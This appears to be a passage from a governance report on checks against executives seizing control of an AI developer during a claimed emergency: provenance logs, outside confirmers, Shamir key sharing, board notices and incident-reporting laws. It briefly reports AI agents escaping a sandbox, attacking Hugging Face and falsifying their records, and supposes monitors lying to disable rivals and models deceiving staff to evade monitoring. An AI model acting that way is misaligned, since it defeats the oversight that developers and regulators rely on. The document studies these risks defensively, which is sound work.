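An executive who can't rewrite the log may stop it instead. The sorting rule requires a shutdown to wait, because it weakens a check. But an administrator may still obey an improper order, so the shutdown also has to be visible outside the company. If the outside recipients expect a root every minute, they will notice within minutes when none arrives. They should then contact the independent directors directly, since the executive may control the company's own alerts.

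If someone leaves the log running but sends selected work around it, the omission is harder to detect because the roots would keep arriving on time. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their recorder does not capture actions that bypass it, and that nobody can detect the omission from the log alone.

Certificate Transparency's designers intend browsers to eventually refuse any certificate that is not in a log, which would force issuers to log every certificate. A developer could similarly configure the server that holds its model weights to release nothing until the log returns a receipt. The head of OpenBrain would then have had to persuade someone to change the server's configuration as well as to stop watching it.

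Someone would still control the server's software. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which special hardware signs a statement identifying the program that is running. An outsider could compare this with the approved version and notice if an administrator had installed a version that doesn't keep logs. They have not built this part, and stolen signing keys or unmonitored access to the model's weights could defeat it.

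Refusing unlogged requests could also hurt the company in a real attack, because an intruder could lock out the defenders by disabling the log. Containment actions should therefore go ahead without a receipt. The systems that carry out these actions can keep their own records and add them to the log once it is restored. Access to the weights should stay blocked until then.

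## Confirmation from outside before powers take effect

A gate keeps certain emergency powers switched off until external confirmers have seen the evidence for a crisis claim and agreed. This would stop an executive from taking those powers without outside agreement, which other checks can't do. A verification team can report that a claim is probably false, and a provenance log can show where it came from, but the executive could still act on it.

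Executives can take most centralizing steps without declaring an emergency, so outside confirmation should be required for a list of actions that the developer draws up in advance. The list should include actions such as giving someone unlogged access to the model weights, switching off a monitor or skipping a safety review, but not containment actions.

### From request to decision

In the earlier example, a monitoring agent reports that an engineer is stealing model weights, and an executive wants unlogged access to investigate. The request would go through four steps:

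1. The executive submits the claim form, the verification team's report with any dissents, and the exact wording of the power: who would hold it, over which systems, for what purpose and until when.
2. Three external confirmers read the original records. Each also gets at least one record directly from its source, for instance by calling the network provider, so that the company does not control everything they see.
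3. Each confirmer answers two questions in writing before talking to the others. Is the threat probably real? Would this power reduce the danger by more than containment already has?
4. If at least two confirmers answer yes to both, they sign an order granting the power, or a narrower version of it, with a sunset. Otherwise they sign a refusal with reasons. The company's independent directors receive a copy either way.

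The confirmers might accept that a theft took place but still refuse the executive's request. They could instead give a named investigator logged access to the engineer's files for 72 hours.

A confirmer may be asleep, on a plane or cut off by the attack. Silence should count as a refusal, because otherwise someone could win approval by blocking the confirmers' phones. So that the company can still act, each confirmer should have two named deputies, and the first should take over after an hour without an answer. The company should test the contact list every month, at odd hours. If none of the nine people can be reached, containment continues and the listed powers stay off.

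A vote of two to one is enough for a first grant, and the order should include the dissenter's reasons. After a refusal, the executive may reapply with new evidence, but only to the same confirmers. Otherwise, the executive could keep asking new ones until two agreed. If the confirmers accept that the threat is real but disagree about the remedy, the order should include only the measures that at least two of them accept.

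### What each extra confirmation is worth

Suppose that 1 crisis claim in 100 is real, and that each check confirms 90% of real threats but also wrongly confirms 5% of false ones. The figures are invented. Out of 100,000 claims, independent checks would leave the following:

| Checks passed | Real claims left | False claims left | Chance that a remaining claim is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
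| One | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| Two | 810 | 248 | 77% |
| Three | 729 | 12 | 98% |

For *n* independent checks, the last column is 0.01 × 0.9ⁿ divided by (0.01 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.99 × 0.05ⁿ).

If a check catches nine in ten real threats but also confirms 5% of false claims, it will produce more than five wrong confirmations for every right one, because false claims are so much more common here. If a company granted emergency powers on its own team's confirmation alone, the threat would be unreal about 85% of the time.

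The gain from the second check depends on the two checks making errors independently. Suppose instead that the second check repeats the first one's mistake half the time, perhaps because both rely on the same forged log. Then 2,475 of the 4,950 false claims that passed the first check also pass the second. Of the other 2,475, the second check wrongly passes 5%, or about 124, through ordinary error. That leaves 2,599 false claims and 810 real ones, so a twice-confirmed claim has only about a 24% chance of being real.

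Adding confirmers barely helps if the same forged log can mislead them all. Even if every later confirmer made no other errors, 900 real claims and 2,475 false ones would still pass, so only about 27% of the claims that passed would be real. One confirmer with a separate source of evidence therefore helps more than several who read the company's files.

Requiring three checks to be unanimous also rejects 271 of the 1,000 real threats. If the verification team confirms a claim and any two of three independent confirmers then agree, about 875 real threats pass, along with only 36 false ones. This rule rejects far fewer real threats than unanimity does, and it is nearly as reliable, since about 96% of the claims that pass are real.

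### Missile warnings in 1979 and 1980

American officers faced a similar problem during the Cold War, with minutes to decide whether a computer's warning of nuclear attack was true. On 9 November 1979, screens showed a large Soviet missile attack at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for such attacks, at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, and at the Pentagon. The screens matched because NORAD's computer fed them all, and test data had got into the live system. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no launch, and decided within about six minutes that the alarm was false. By then, fighters and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

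On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Its officers telephoned NORAD, where staff saw no sign of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines while commanders checked. The false warning came back three days later, and engineers traced it to a faulty 46-cent computer chip. NORAD's equipment constantly sent test messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had changed some zeros to twos.

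Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater investigated the incidents for the Senate Armed Services Committee. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), counts 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings from January 1979 to June 1980, or almost seven a day. Officers held another 147, about two a week, to evaluate readings that might have meant an attack. Only a few alarms led to the next stage, a Threat Assessment Conference of senior commanders. None led to a Missile Attack Conference, which would have brought in the president.

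Separate sensors made these quick rejections possible. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's launch and radars detect the missile in flight, so a single fault is unlikely to make both show the same false attack. In November 1979, the screens in three command centres shared an error, so their agreement only looked like separate confirmation.

No attack came in those years, so the counts show that the system could reject false alarms but not that it would have recognised a real attack in time. Nobody was trying to fool the sensors, either. A spy or a misaligned AI inside a developer might forge two sources if it knew which ones the confirmers would consult, so the confirmers should choose at least one source without telling the developer beforehand.

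### Who declares the emergency and who gains from it

The Roman Republic separated the people who declared an emergency from the person who received emergency powers. On the Senate's advice, one of the two consuls who headed the government named someone else as dictator. The dictator outranked the consuls for at most six months. In *The Law of the Exception* (2004), John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino use this arrangement as a model for modern constitutions. They stress that the dictator's task was to restore the existing order, not to change it.

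The separation removes a motive for seeing emergencies that aren't there. It also gave the consuls a reason not to ask for a dictator, because they lost authority to the person they appointed. Under Article 16 of France's constitution, by contrast, the president consults others but personally decides whether an emergency exists and then uses the powers. Charles de Gaulle invoked it in April 1961 against a revolt by generals in Algiers. The revolt collapsed within days, but he kept the powers until the end of September.

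An AI developer could follow the Roman pattern and not let an executive hold a power that he or she requested. The independent directors would choose the holder, perhaps a security investigator from another part of the company. An executive who wanted personal access to the weights would then have much less reason to request the power, while one who sincerely feared a spy would lose little.

In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes making emergency powers harder to keep as time passes. A president could act alone only until the legislature had time to consider the matter. A simple majority could then approve the powers for about two months. Further extensions would need majorities of 60%, then 70%, then 80%, so a government would have to persuade more and more of its opponents that the danger persisted.

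The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 has no such escalation. A president can declare an emergency, use the powers it unlocks and renew it each year by notice. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto the resolution. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it for more than four decades.

The intervals should be much shorter for a developer than Ackerman's, because a few days can be enough to copy weights or retrain a model. Two of the three confirmers could grant a power for 72 hours, and all three would have to agree to renew it for another 72. Any later renewal should also need a majority of the independent directors, and every renewal should need evidence gathered since the previous vote. The power would lapse if the vote failed or never took place. This would sometimes end a power that the company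 still needed, but by the second week its ordinary approval process should have had time to act.

South Africa's constitution has a milder version of Ackerman's escalation. A simple majority of the National Assembly can extend a state of emergency the first time, but later extensions need 60%. But during the Covid-19 pandemic, the government instead declared a "national state of disaster" under an ordinary statute that let a minister extend it a month at a time. The state of disaster lasted two years. An executive at an AI developer who faces strict approval requirements might likewise relabel an emergency power as a routine security measure. The list of actions helps here because unlogged access to the weights needs approval whatever the executive calls it.

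### Keys, contracts and charters

A developer can enforce part of the gate with cryptography. It could encrypt its stored weights or configure its access system to reject certain changes unless they carry the confirmers' digital signature. No single confirmer should hold the whole key, because an attacker could then steal it from one person.

Adi Shamir's *How to Share a Secret* (1979) describes how to divide a key so that any two of three people can use it. Suppose the key is 7. The company picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*. It gives each confirmer one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two confirmers can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A confirmer with only one point learns nothing about the key, because lines through that point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers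 and arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.

However, once two confirmers have reconstructed a key, someone could keep it and reuse it. Threshold signatures avoid this by letting two confirmers jointly sign an order without assembling the key. The access system then checks the signature, grants only the access specified in the order, and ends that access when the order expires.

Outside key holders already help protect the internet's naming system. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates it, needs at least three of seven outside volunteers to attend a ceremony before it can use the master signing key at one of its two sites. In February 2020, a safe that would not open delayed a ceremony by several days. ICANN schedules its ceremonies well ahead, so the delay did little harm, but a developer under attack would need spare equipment and confirmers who could sign from several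 places.

Cryptography cannot enforce everything. Computers have to decrypt the weights to run a model, and an administrator who controls those computers might copy the weights without asking for a signature. That copy would remain after the emergency power expires. Other powers on the list, such as skipping a safety review, may not require a cryptographic key.

Contracts and company charters can cover these cases, though less reliably. A developer could promise its confirmers in a contract that it will not take the listed actions without their consent. They could ask a court to enforce the promise, but the court might act only after the damage is done. The company could also write the gate into its certificate of incorporation, perhaps by giving an outside trust a special share with a right of consent. But emergency bylaws in Delaware can override the certificate, so a board might try to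 suspend the gate during the kind of emergency it was written for. A contract with an outside body should be harder for the board to set aside on its own. The company would do best to use keys for weights and logs, and contracts for everything else.

### The candidates now available

No candidate is publicly known to have the right to block an emergency power at a frontier developer. The candidates differ considerably in how suitable they are in other ways.

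| Candidate | Access | Independence | Speed | Can it block a decision now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR staff at Anthropic | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Nonprofit, but chosen by Anthropic | Potentially hours, since they are on site | No |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Limited to agreed subjects | Chosen by OpenAI, on terms that differ | Potentially hours on those subjects | No |
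| Government AI institutes | Mostly models offered for testing | Outside the company, but not outside politics | Slow without a standing arrangement | No |
| Auditors under California's new laws | Whatever the client agrees to | Legal rules on conflicts of interest | Suited to planned audits | No |
| Rival developers | None by default | Poor, because they compete | Potentially hours for facts about their own systems | No |

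The nonprofit METR comes closest to what the gate needs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team has six people, with company hardware and office space, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, model architecture or legally privileged information. The exclusion of privileged information could matter in a spy hunt, because a company that investigates through its lawyers may be able to claim privilege over much of the evidence. A confirmer would need a way to see that evidence before voting.

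Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize publicly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Redactions matter less to a confirmer, who must see the evidence but doesn't have to publish it. However, they make it harder for anyone else to learn whether the confirmer was fooled. METR also found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even good access to the evidence will not always settle a claim.

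Anthropic compares these evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But bank examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to stop an activity, and METR has no such agency behind it. Anthropic writes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it remains responsible for the safety of its models. If METR had to confirm a crisis claim before emergency powers took effect, Anthropic would give up part of its final say.

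OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that this looks much like contract work for OpenAI.

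In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics cited in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the terms fall well short of that. No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility.

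These limits may be tolerable for a planned study, but they would severely hamper a confirmer. The engineer who knows that a suspicious transfer was an authorized backup may not be an approved contact, and an executive could cite security to withhold the log that disproves the claim. The pilots are also temporary. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement on 16 November 2026, they will end in March 2027, and there might be nobody in place to check a claim that arrived in April.

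Government institutes could contribute evidence that a nonprofit cannot get. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models under agreements with developers. Their governments also have intelligence services that may know whether a foreign state is trying to steal weights. But neither institute is known to have a vote on a developer's internal decisions. Even a regulator that can order a model off the market may have no authority over who in the company receives a credential.

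Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 may eventually supply more auditors. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", which would assess the risks of AI systems. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organizations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees that depend on the result, and requires them to reach their conclusions free of the company's control. The law does not require any developer to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls the framework voluntary.

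AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors may not audit compliance with state law. According to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, or take an audit if a financial interest would impair their objectivity. People will be able to report an auditor's misconduct to the state. A developer could adopt these rules for its outside confirmers now. An audit firm would still need a round-the-clock contract and prior knowledge of the company's systems to answer within hours.

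Rival developers have the expertise to check a crisis claim, and VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in simulated situations in 2025. But a rival could gain from refusing to confirm a real emergency, or from learning about a weakness while reviewing the claim. Rivals are therefore better suited to supplying evidence than to voting on whether the powers take effect. A rival could search its own records for a stolen credential, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI contacted it. What it said about its own breakthrough would be much weaker evidence.

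How long confirmation takes depends heavily on the question. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, but narrower inquiries could establish basic facts sooner. Confirmers would start from the verification team's work and need only test the facts that the requested power depends on. They could do this in hours only if they already had accounts, security clearances and working knowledge of the systems.

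A sensible panel might consist of an embedded evaluator, a government specialist with access to intelligence reports, and someone used to deciding whether an intrusive power is justified, such as a retired judge. They should not all analyze the evidence with the same AI model, or with the one the verification team used, because one model's mistake could then mislead everyone.

### If leaders abolish the gate

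A chief executive who controls the board could cancel the contracts, dismiss the confirmers and replace the access system. Rome's safeguards failed in much the same way, because a man with enough soldiers could ignore the rule about who may declare an emergency. The traditional dictatorship had gone unused for 120 years when Sulla, whose army had taken the city, became dictator without a time limit in 82 BC. Julius Caesar later became dictator for life.

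Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that some cannot be removed by one person, and that others become harder to remove if they work efficiently and people understand why they exist. Leaders may also consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity, and requiring outside confirmation could deny them one. An executive who had never planned a takeover would be less likely to attempt one during a spy scare if they first had to dismantle a public safeguard.

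The company can make removing the confirmation requirement slow and visible. It could agree that any change to the requirement takes effect only after 90 days' public notice and never while a crisis claim is pending. The confirmers should be free to announce their own dismissal. An executive would then have to remove the requirement before there was an emergency to cite, and find engineers willing to rebuild the technical locks that enforce it. The need for willing engineers would be a much weaker obstacle if obedient AI agents could do the work, so the locks need to be in systems that neither the executive nor the company's AI agents can change alone.

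### The lever it gives to outsiders

The gate also gives its confirmers power over the company. A government could threaten to refuse a request unless the developer handed over a model or dropped a lawsuit. A confirmer might leak secrets, or refuse a request out of fear of blame. A foreign spy could keep investigators away by compromising only two people.

The terms of the gate can limit this power. Confirmers can refuse a listed action or grant a narrower version of it, but they cannot give orders, start an emergency, or interfere with containment or ordinary work. A request needs votes from two of the three confirmers, so a government holding one seat cannot block it alone. Written reasons would make an improper refusal easier to expose, at least to the independent directors.

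However, a government with one seat on the panel may control two votes if it can put legal or financial pressure on a nonprofit evaluator that holds another. A confirmer in another country would reduce that risk, but officials might refuse to show a foreigner the intelligence behind a claim. A developer may therefore have to choose between a panel that can see all the intelligence and one that no single government can dominate. It should choose before an alarm, when neither its leaders nor the government knows who would benefit.

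## Duties to tell the board and regulators

An executive who takes an emergency power without asking the external confirmers is unlikely to tell them afterward. Directors and regulators therefore need another way to find out, because directors can dismiss the executive and regulators can investigate the company. But Delaware law leaves each board to design its own warning system, and the reporting laws for AI developers mostly cover deaths, injuries and other serious harm. As a result, a developer can give one person control of its model weights without a clear duty to report the change to anyone.

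### What Delaware law expects of a board

Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information, and must then pay attention to that information. This is called the *Caremark* duty, after a 1996 Delaware Court of Chancery decision. Shareholders who sue must show bad faith, which requires more than carelessness. The directors must have had no such system at all or knowingly ignored the one they had.

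In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a case of this kind to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, managers had received repeated test results showing contamination. The board had no food-safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject and no rule requiring managers to pass the results on. The court held that directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor a risk so central to the business.

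A court would probably regard the security of model weights and the control of dangerous AI systems as equally central to a frontier developer. Its board would then need a way to hear about a suspected theft or a rogue model, but *Marchand* sets no deadline and no rule for which alarms must reach directors. A 2023 Chancery decision about McDonald's held that officers also have a duty to report upward when they see serious warning signs in their own area of responsibility.

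Shareholders of the software company SolarWinds made the *Caremark* argument after hackers used its product to break into its customers' systems. They alleged that the board had not discussed cybersecurity once in the two years before the attack became public. The Court of Chancery dismissed the case in 2022, partly because the shareholders had not linked the board's failure to any breach of law by the company. A *Caremark* claim about a rival's breakthrough would be weaker still, because courts rarely hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk. The new AI safety laws may help future plaintiffs, since a board that ignored violations of those laws would be ignoring illegal conduct, but any judgment would still come years after the emergency.

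Directors can also inspect company records under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, if their purpose is reasonably related to their role as directors. But a director who has not heard about a crisis claim will not know which records to request.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, can choose a majority of the company's directors and is entitled to notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main safety document, required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to share major decisions about a model's safeguards with the board and the trust before carrying them out. Staff could report breaches of the policy anonymously, and reports about the officer would go to a director.

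Anthropic has since rewritten that policy. The 2025 text required notice of decisions about models and breaches of the policy, so an executive who used unlogged access to look for a spy could have argued that neither requirement applied.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Under terms OpenAI settled with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release. Its chair may attend meetings of the company's board. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company's leaders decide on safeguards after an internal group advises them. The committee can demand information and review those decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee can use its powers only after someone has told it what is happening.

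Outside auditors might help. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, the task force's vice chair, has suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while the government remains able to check compliance. A data-storage executive quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience* said auditors need the underlying records. A yearly audit would come too late for a particular emergency, but auditors could check whether earlier notices had reached the directors.

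### What an emergency notice should contain

A developer should notify its independent directors whenever a crisis claim leads to a change in who can do what. It should tell them within an hour about any action listed as requiring outside confirmation, and within a day about containment actions. The change triggers the notice, so nobody has to decide first whether the claim is true.

The notice should contain:

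- the claim in one or two sentences, marked "unverified", "confirmed" or "rejected", with the claim form attached;
- every permission that has changed since the claim arrived, with its old and new holders;
- every check that someone has paused, narrowed or skipped;
- the people who know about the claim, and those whom leaders have decided not to tell;
- the verification team's latest estimate, with any dissent;
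- the name of the person who wrote the notice, and any passages that an AI system drafted;
- the regulators that the company may have to notify, with each deadline.

In the case of the engineer suspected of stealing weights, the notice might read: "At 3:10 a.m. a monitoring agent reported that an engineer was copying model weights. The report is unverified. Security staff revoked the engineer's credential and paused transfers. At 4 a.m. an administrator gave the chief executive unlogged access to the weights. Nobody has asked the external confirmers." A director can see without technical knowledge that the last two sentences need explaining.

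### A route that nobody inside can filter

Managers normally prepare a board's papers, and directors may use an AI assistant to summarize them. The managers or the assistant could leave out the sentence about the chief executive. In the Prometheus scenario, the directors had taken advice for months from the same AI system that raised the alarm.

It would be safer for the access system to automatically send each change on the list to a law firm that works only for the independent directors. A person at the firm would telephone the directors, read out the change and send them the original record. Because AI can imitate voices, the caller and each director should exchange a code they agreed on in person. If fewer than two directors answered within two hours, the firm would call the trustees or safety committee. Directors should read the original record before asking any AI system about it.

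An administrator might block the message, so the access system should send the firm an hourly report even when nothing has changed. A missing report would then raise an alarm. The firm should also compare the reports with the copies of the log's roots held outside the company. Every few months, it should test the whole route with a practice notice that neither the executives nor the AI agents know about in advance.

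If the claim accuses a director, the firm would tell every director except that one. Directors who are also company executives should not be the only recipients, since emergency bylaws can make officers a majority of the board.

The automatic notice has a large gap because an executive who already has broad access can misuse it without any change in permissions. The head of OpenBrain could have done this with his unmonitored model. In such a case, directors would depend on an employee to tell them.

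### Rules for telling governments

California's law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in final form on March 27, 2026. The RAISE Act shares SB 53's size thresholds and some of its definitions, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and put extra duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

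The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. The United States has no equivalent federal law, only voluntary arrangements and statements by officials.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient | Maximum penalty |
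|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | Death or injury from weight theft, tampering or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception by a model against its developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, for the 24-hour report | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | "Critical safety incidents", defined much as in California | 72 hours after establishing or reasonably believing that one occurred; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for the 24-hour report | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
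| EU, AI Act and code | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or breaches of fundamental-rights law; the code also sets a deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
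| US federal arrangements of October 2026 | Incidents and near misses in which an AI agent escapes its operator's controls | "Immediately", according to officials | NIST, the NSA and affected parties | None stated |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments narrowed some categories of incident to cases of actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million. All frontier developers have to report incidents, but the penalty applies only to large developers.

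New York's 72-hour deadline is stricter than it seems next to the 24-hour one. Warning the police does not replace the separate report to the state, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). New York's attorney general can sue large developers that fail to report or that make false statements, according to EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*.

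Under the European code, a developer has two days to make a first report of serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A fuller account can follow.

The federal position changed several times in autumn 2026. On September 29, AI companies signed a voluntary accord on monitoring and audits that President Trump called "morally binding". In October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies that reporting incidents was a national-security duty and that it would not tolerate late reports. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that the statement specified no penalties, and UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was unclear how officials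 would monitor compliance. The task force then asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

The voluntary practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA followed on October 16. The agencies ask developers to meet their legal duties first and then share further details of incidents and near misses, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force is also considering mandatory reporting and has 120 days from October 4 to make recommendations. Its deadline is therefore February 1, 2027. California may let developers comply with a federal scheme instead of SB 53 if the federal scheme is at least as strict.

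Federal securities law requires a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, according to CNA. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026 and would be subject to this rule once it is public. An unverified claim that model weights were stolen might not trigger the rule, and a change in who controls the weights is not a cybersecurity incident if the company authorized it.

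### When the claim is still unverified

Whether a crisis claim starts a legal reporting deadline depends on the alleged event. Suppose a monitoring agent reports that model weights have been stolen. Under SB 53, the company would have to report a real theft only if it led to death, injury or catastrophic harm. In Europe, a signatory to the code would have five days to report a serious breach once it knew of it. The agent's report alone may not count as knowledge, but a company that delayed its investigation to avoid the deadline would be taking a legal risk.

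Suppose the agent reports that another model has been deceiving staff to escape monitoring. If this is true, California could require the company to report the deception even if nobody was injured, provided that it showed a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to elicit it. California's 15 days begin when the company discovers the incident. New York's 72 hours can begin earlier, when the company learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Matching server logs would probably support that belief, but an uncorroborated message from an AI system might not. The company should therefore record when each piece of evidence arrived and why it did or did not start a reporting period.

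The monitoring agent may also have invented the story to get a rival monitor switched off. Its own deception could then be the reportable incident, and the company's first notice might have named the wrong model. Under SB 53, a developer "may" amend a report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to, even if the report was false. California could easily require a correction.

A claim that a rival is eight weeks from a breakthrough would trigger none of these duties.

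### When leaders have already taken control

A change of control does not trigger any of the rules in the table. An executive could take sole access to the weights, switch off the logs and move computing power to a private project without causing an incident in the legal sense. The federal definition of a control incident excludes instructed actions, so it would not cover an agent that disabled a monitor on the executive's orders. The definition also treats an agent misled by planted instructions as instructed.

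A developer's own published safety framework is the best indirect source of these duties. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework covering its internal governance, the security of unreleased weights and the risk that models used inside the company will get around oversight. If the framework promised a second approval for access to the weights, an executive who skipped that approval would expose the company to a penalty. If leaders changed the framework first, they would have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A signatory to the European code must send the AI Office an updated framework within five business days.

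A developer could therefore make its emergency controls legally enforceable by writing them into its framework. The $1 million penalty is small, at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face it, but a violation could also give shareholders the legal breach that the SolarWinds plaintiffs lacked. However, developers write their own frameworks, so a developer that never promised to require a second approval would not violate its framework by omitting it.

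Regular reports might also reveal a change, though slowly. California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York will require quarterly summaries too, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An executive who took control in the first week of a quarter could have almost three months before the next summary was due, and the summary doesn't have to list who holds which permissions.

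Legislators could close the gap by also requiring a developer to notify the regulator whenever an emergency leads it to suspend a check named in its framework. Within 24 hours, the developer would have to report in confidence which check it suspended, who ordered the suspension and when it would end. It could meet this short deadline without guessing because it would not have to assess the threat.

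### Who heard about the Hugging Face attack, and when

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on July 16, 2026, three days after it ended, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20, contacted Hugging Face, and announced its role on July 21, the date given in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. A spokesperson said OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

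OpenAI recognised its own agents 23 days after the first alert on June 27, and then acted quickly. A reporting deadline that starts with discovery would not have counted those 23 days.

California did not require a report. Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold" (Mission Local, 2026). Nobody had died or been injured, and a spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. The state's attorney general has nevertheless opened an investigation.

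KQED gives a further reason, that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the law excludes only deception in a test designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. Some agents had falsified parts of their own records, so an official could have argued that the exclusion did not apply. The state would still have had to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

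OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. One gap is that the Act does not apply to research and testing on a model before it goes on the market. Most of the attacking agents ran on the unreleased research model. If all of them had, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that it did not have to report the attack to the AI Office.

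OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models in training and evaluation for conduct that could breach another company's security and expose confidential information. This monitoring would address a repeat of the Hugging Face attack, but not an executive's response to a false alarm.

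### Longer delays

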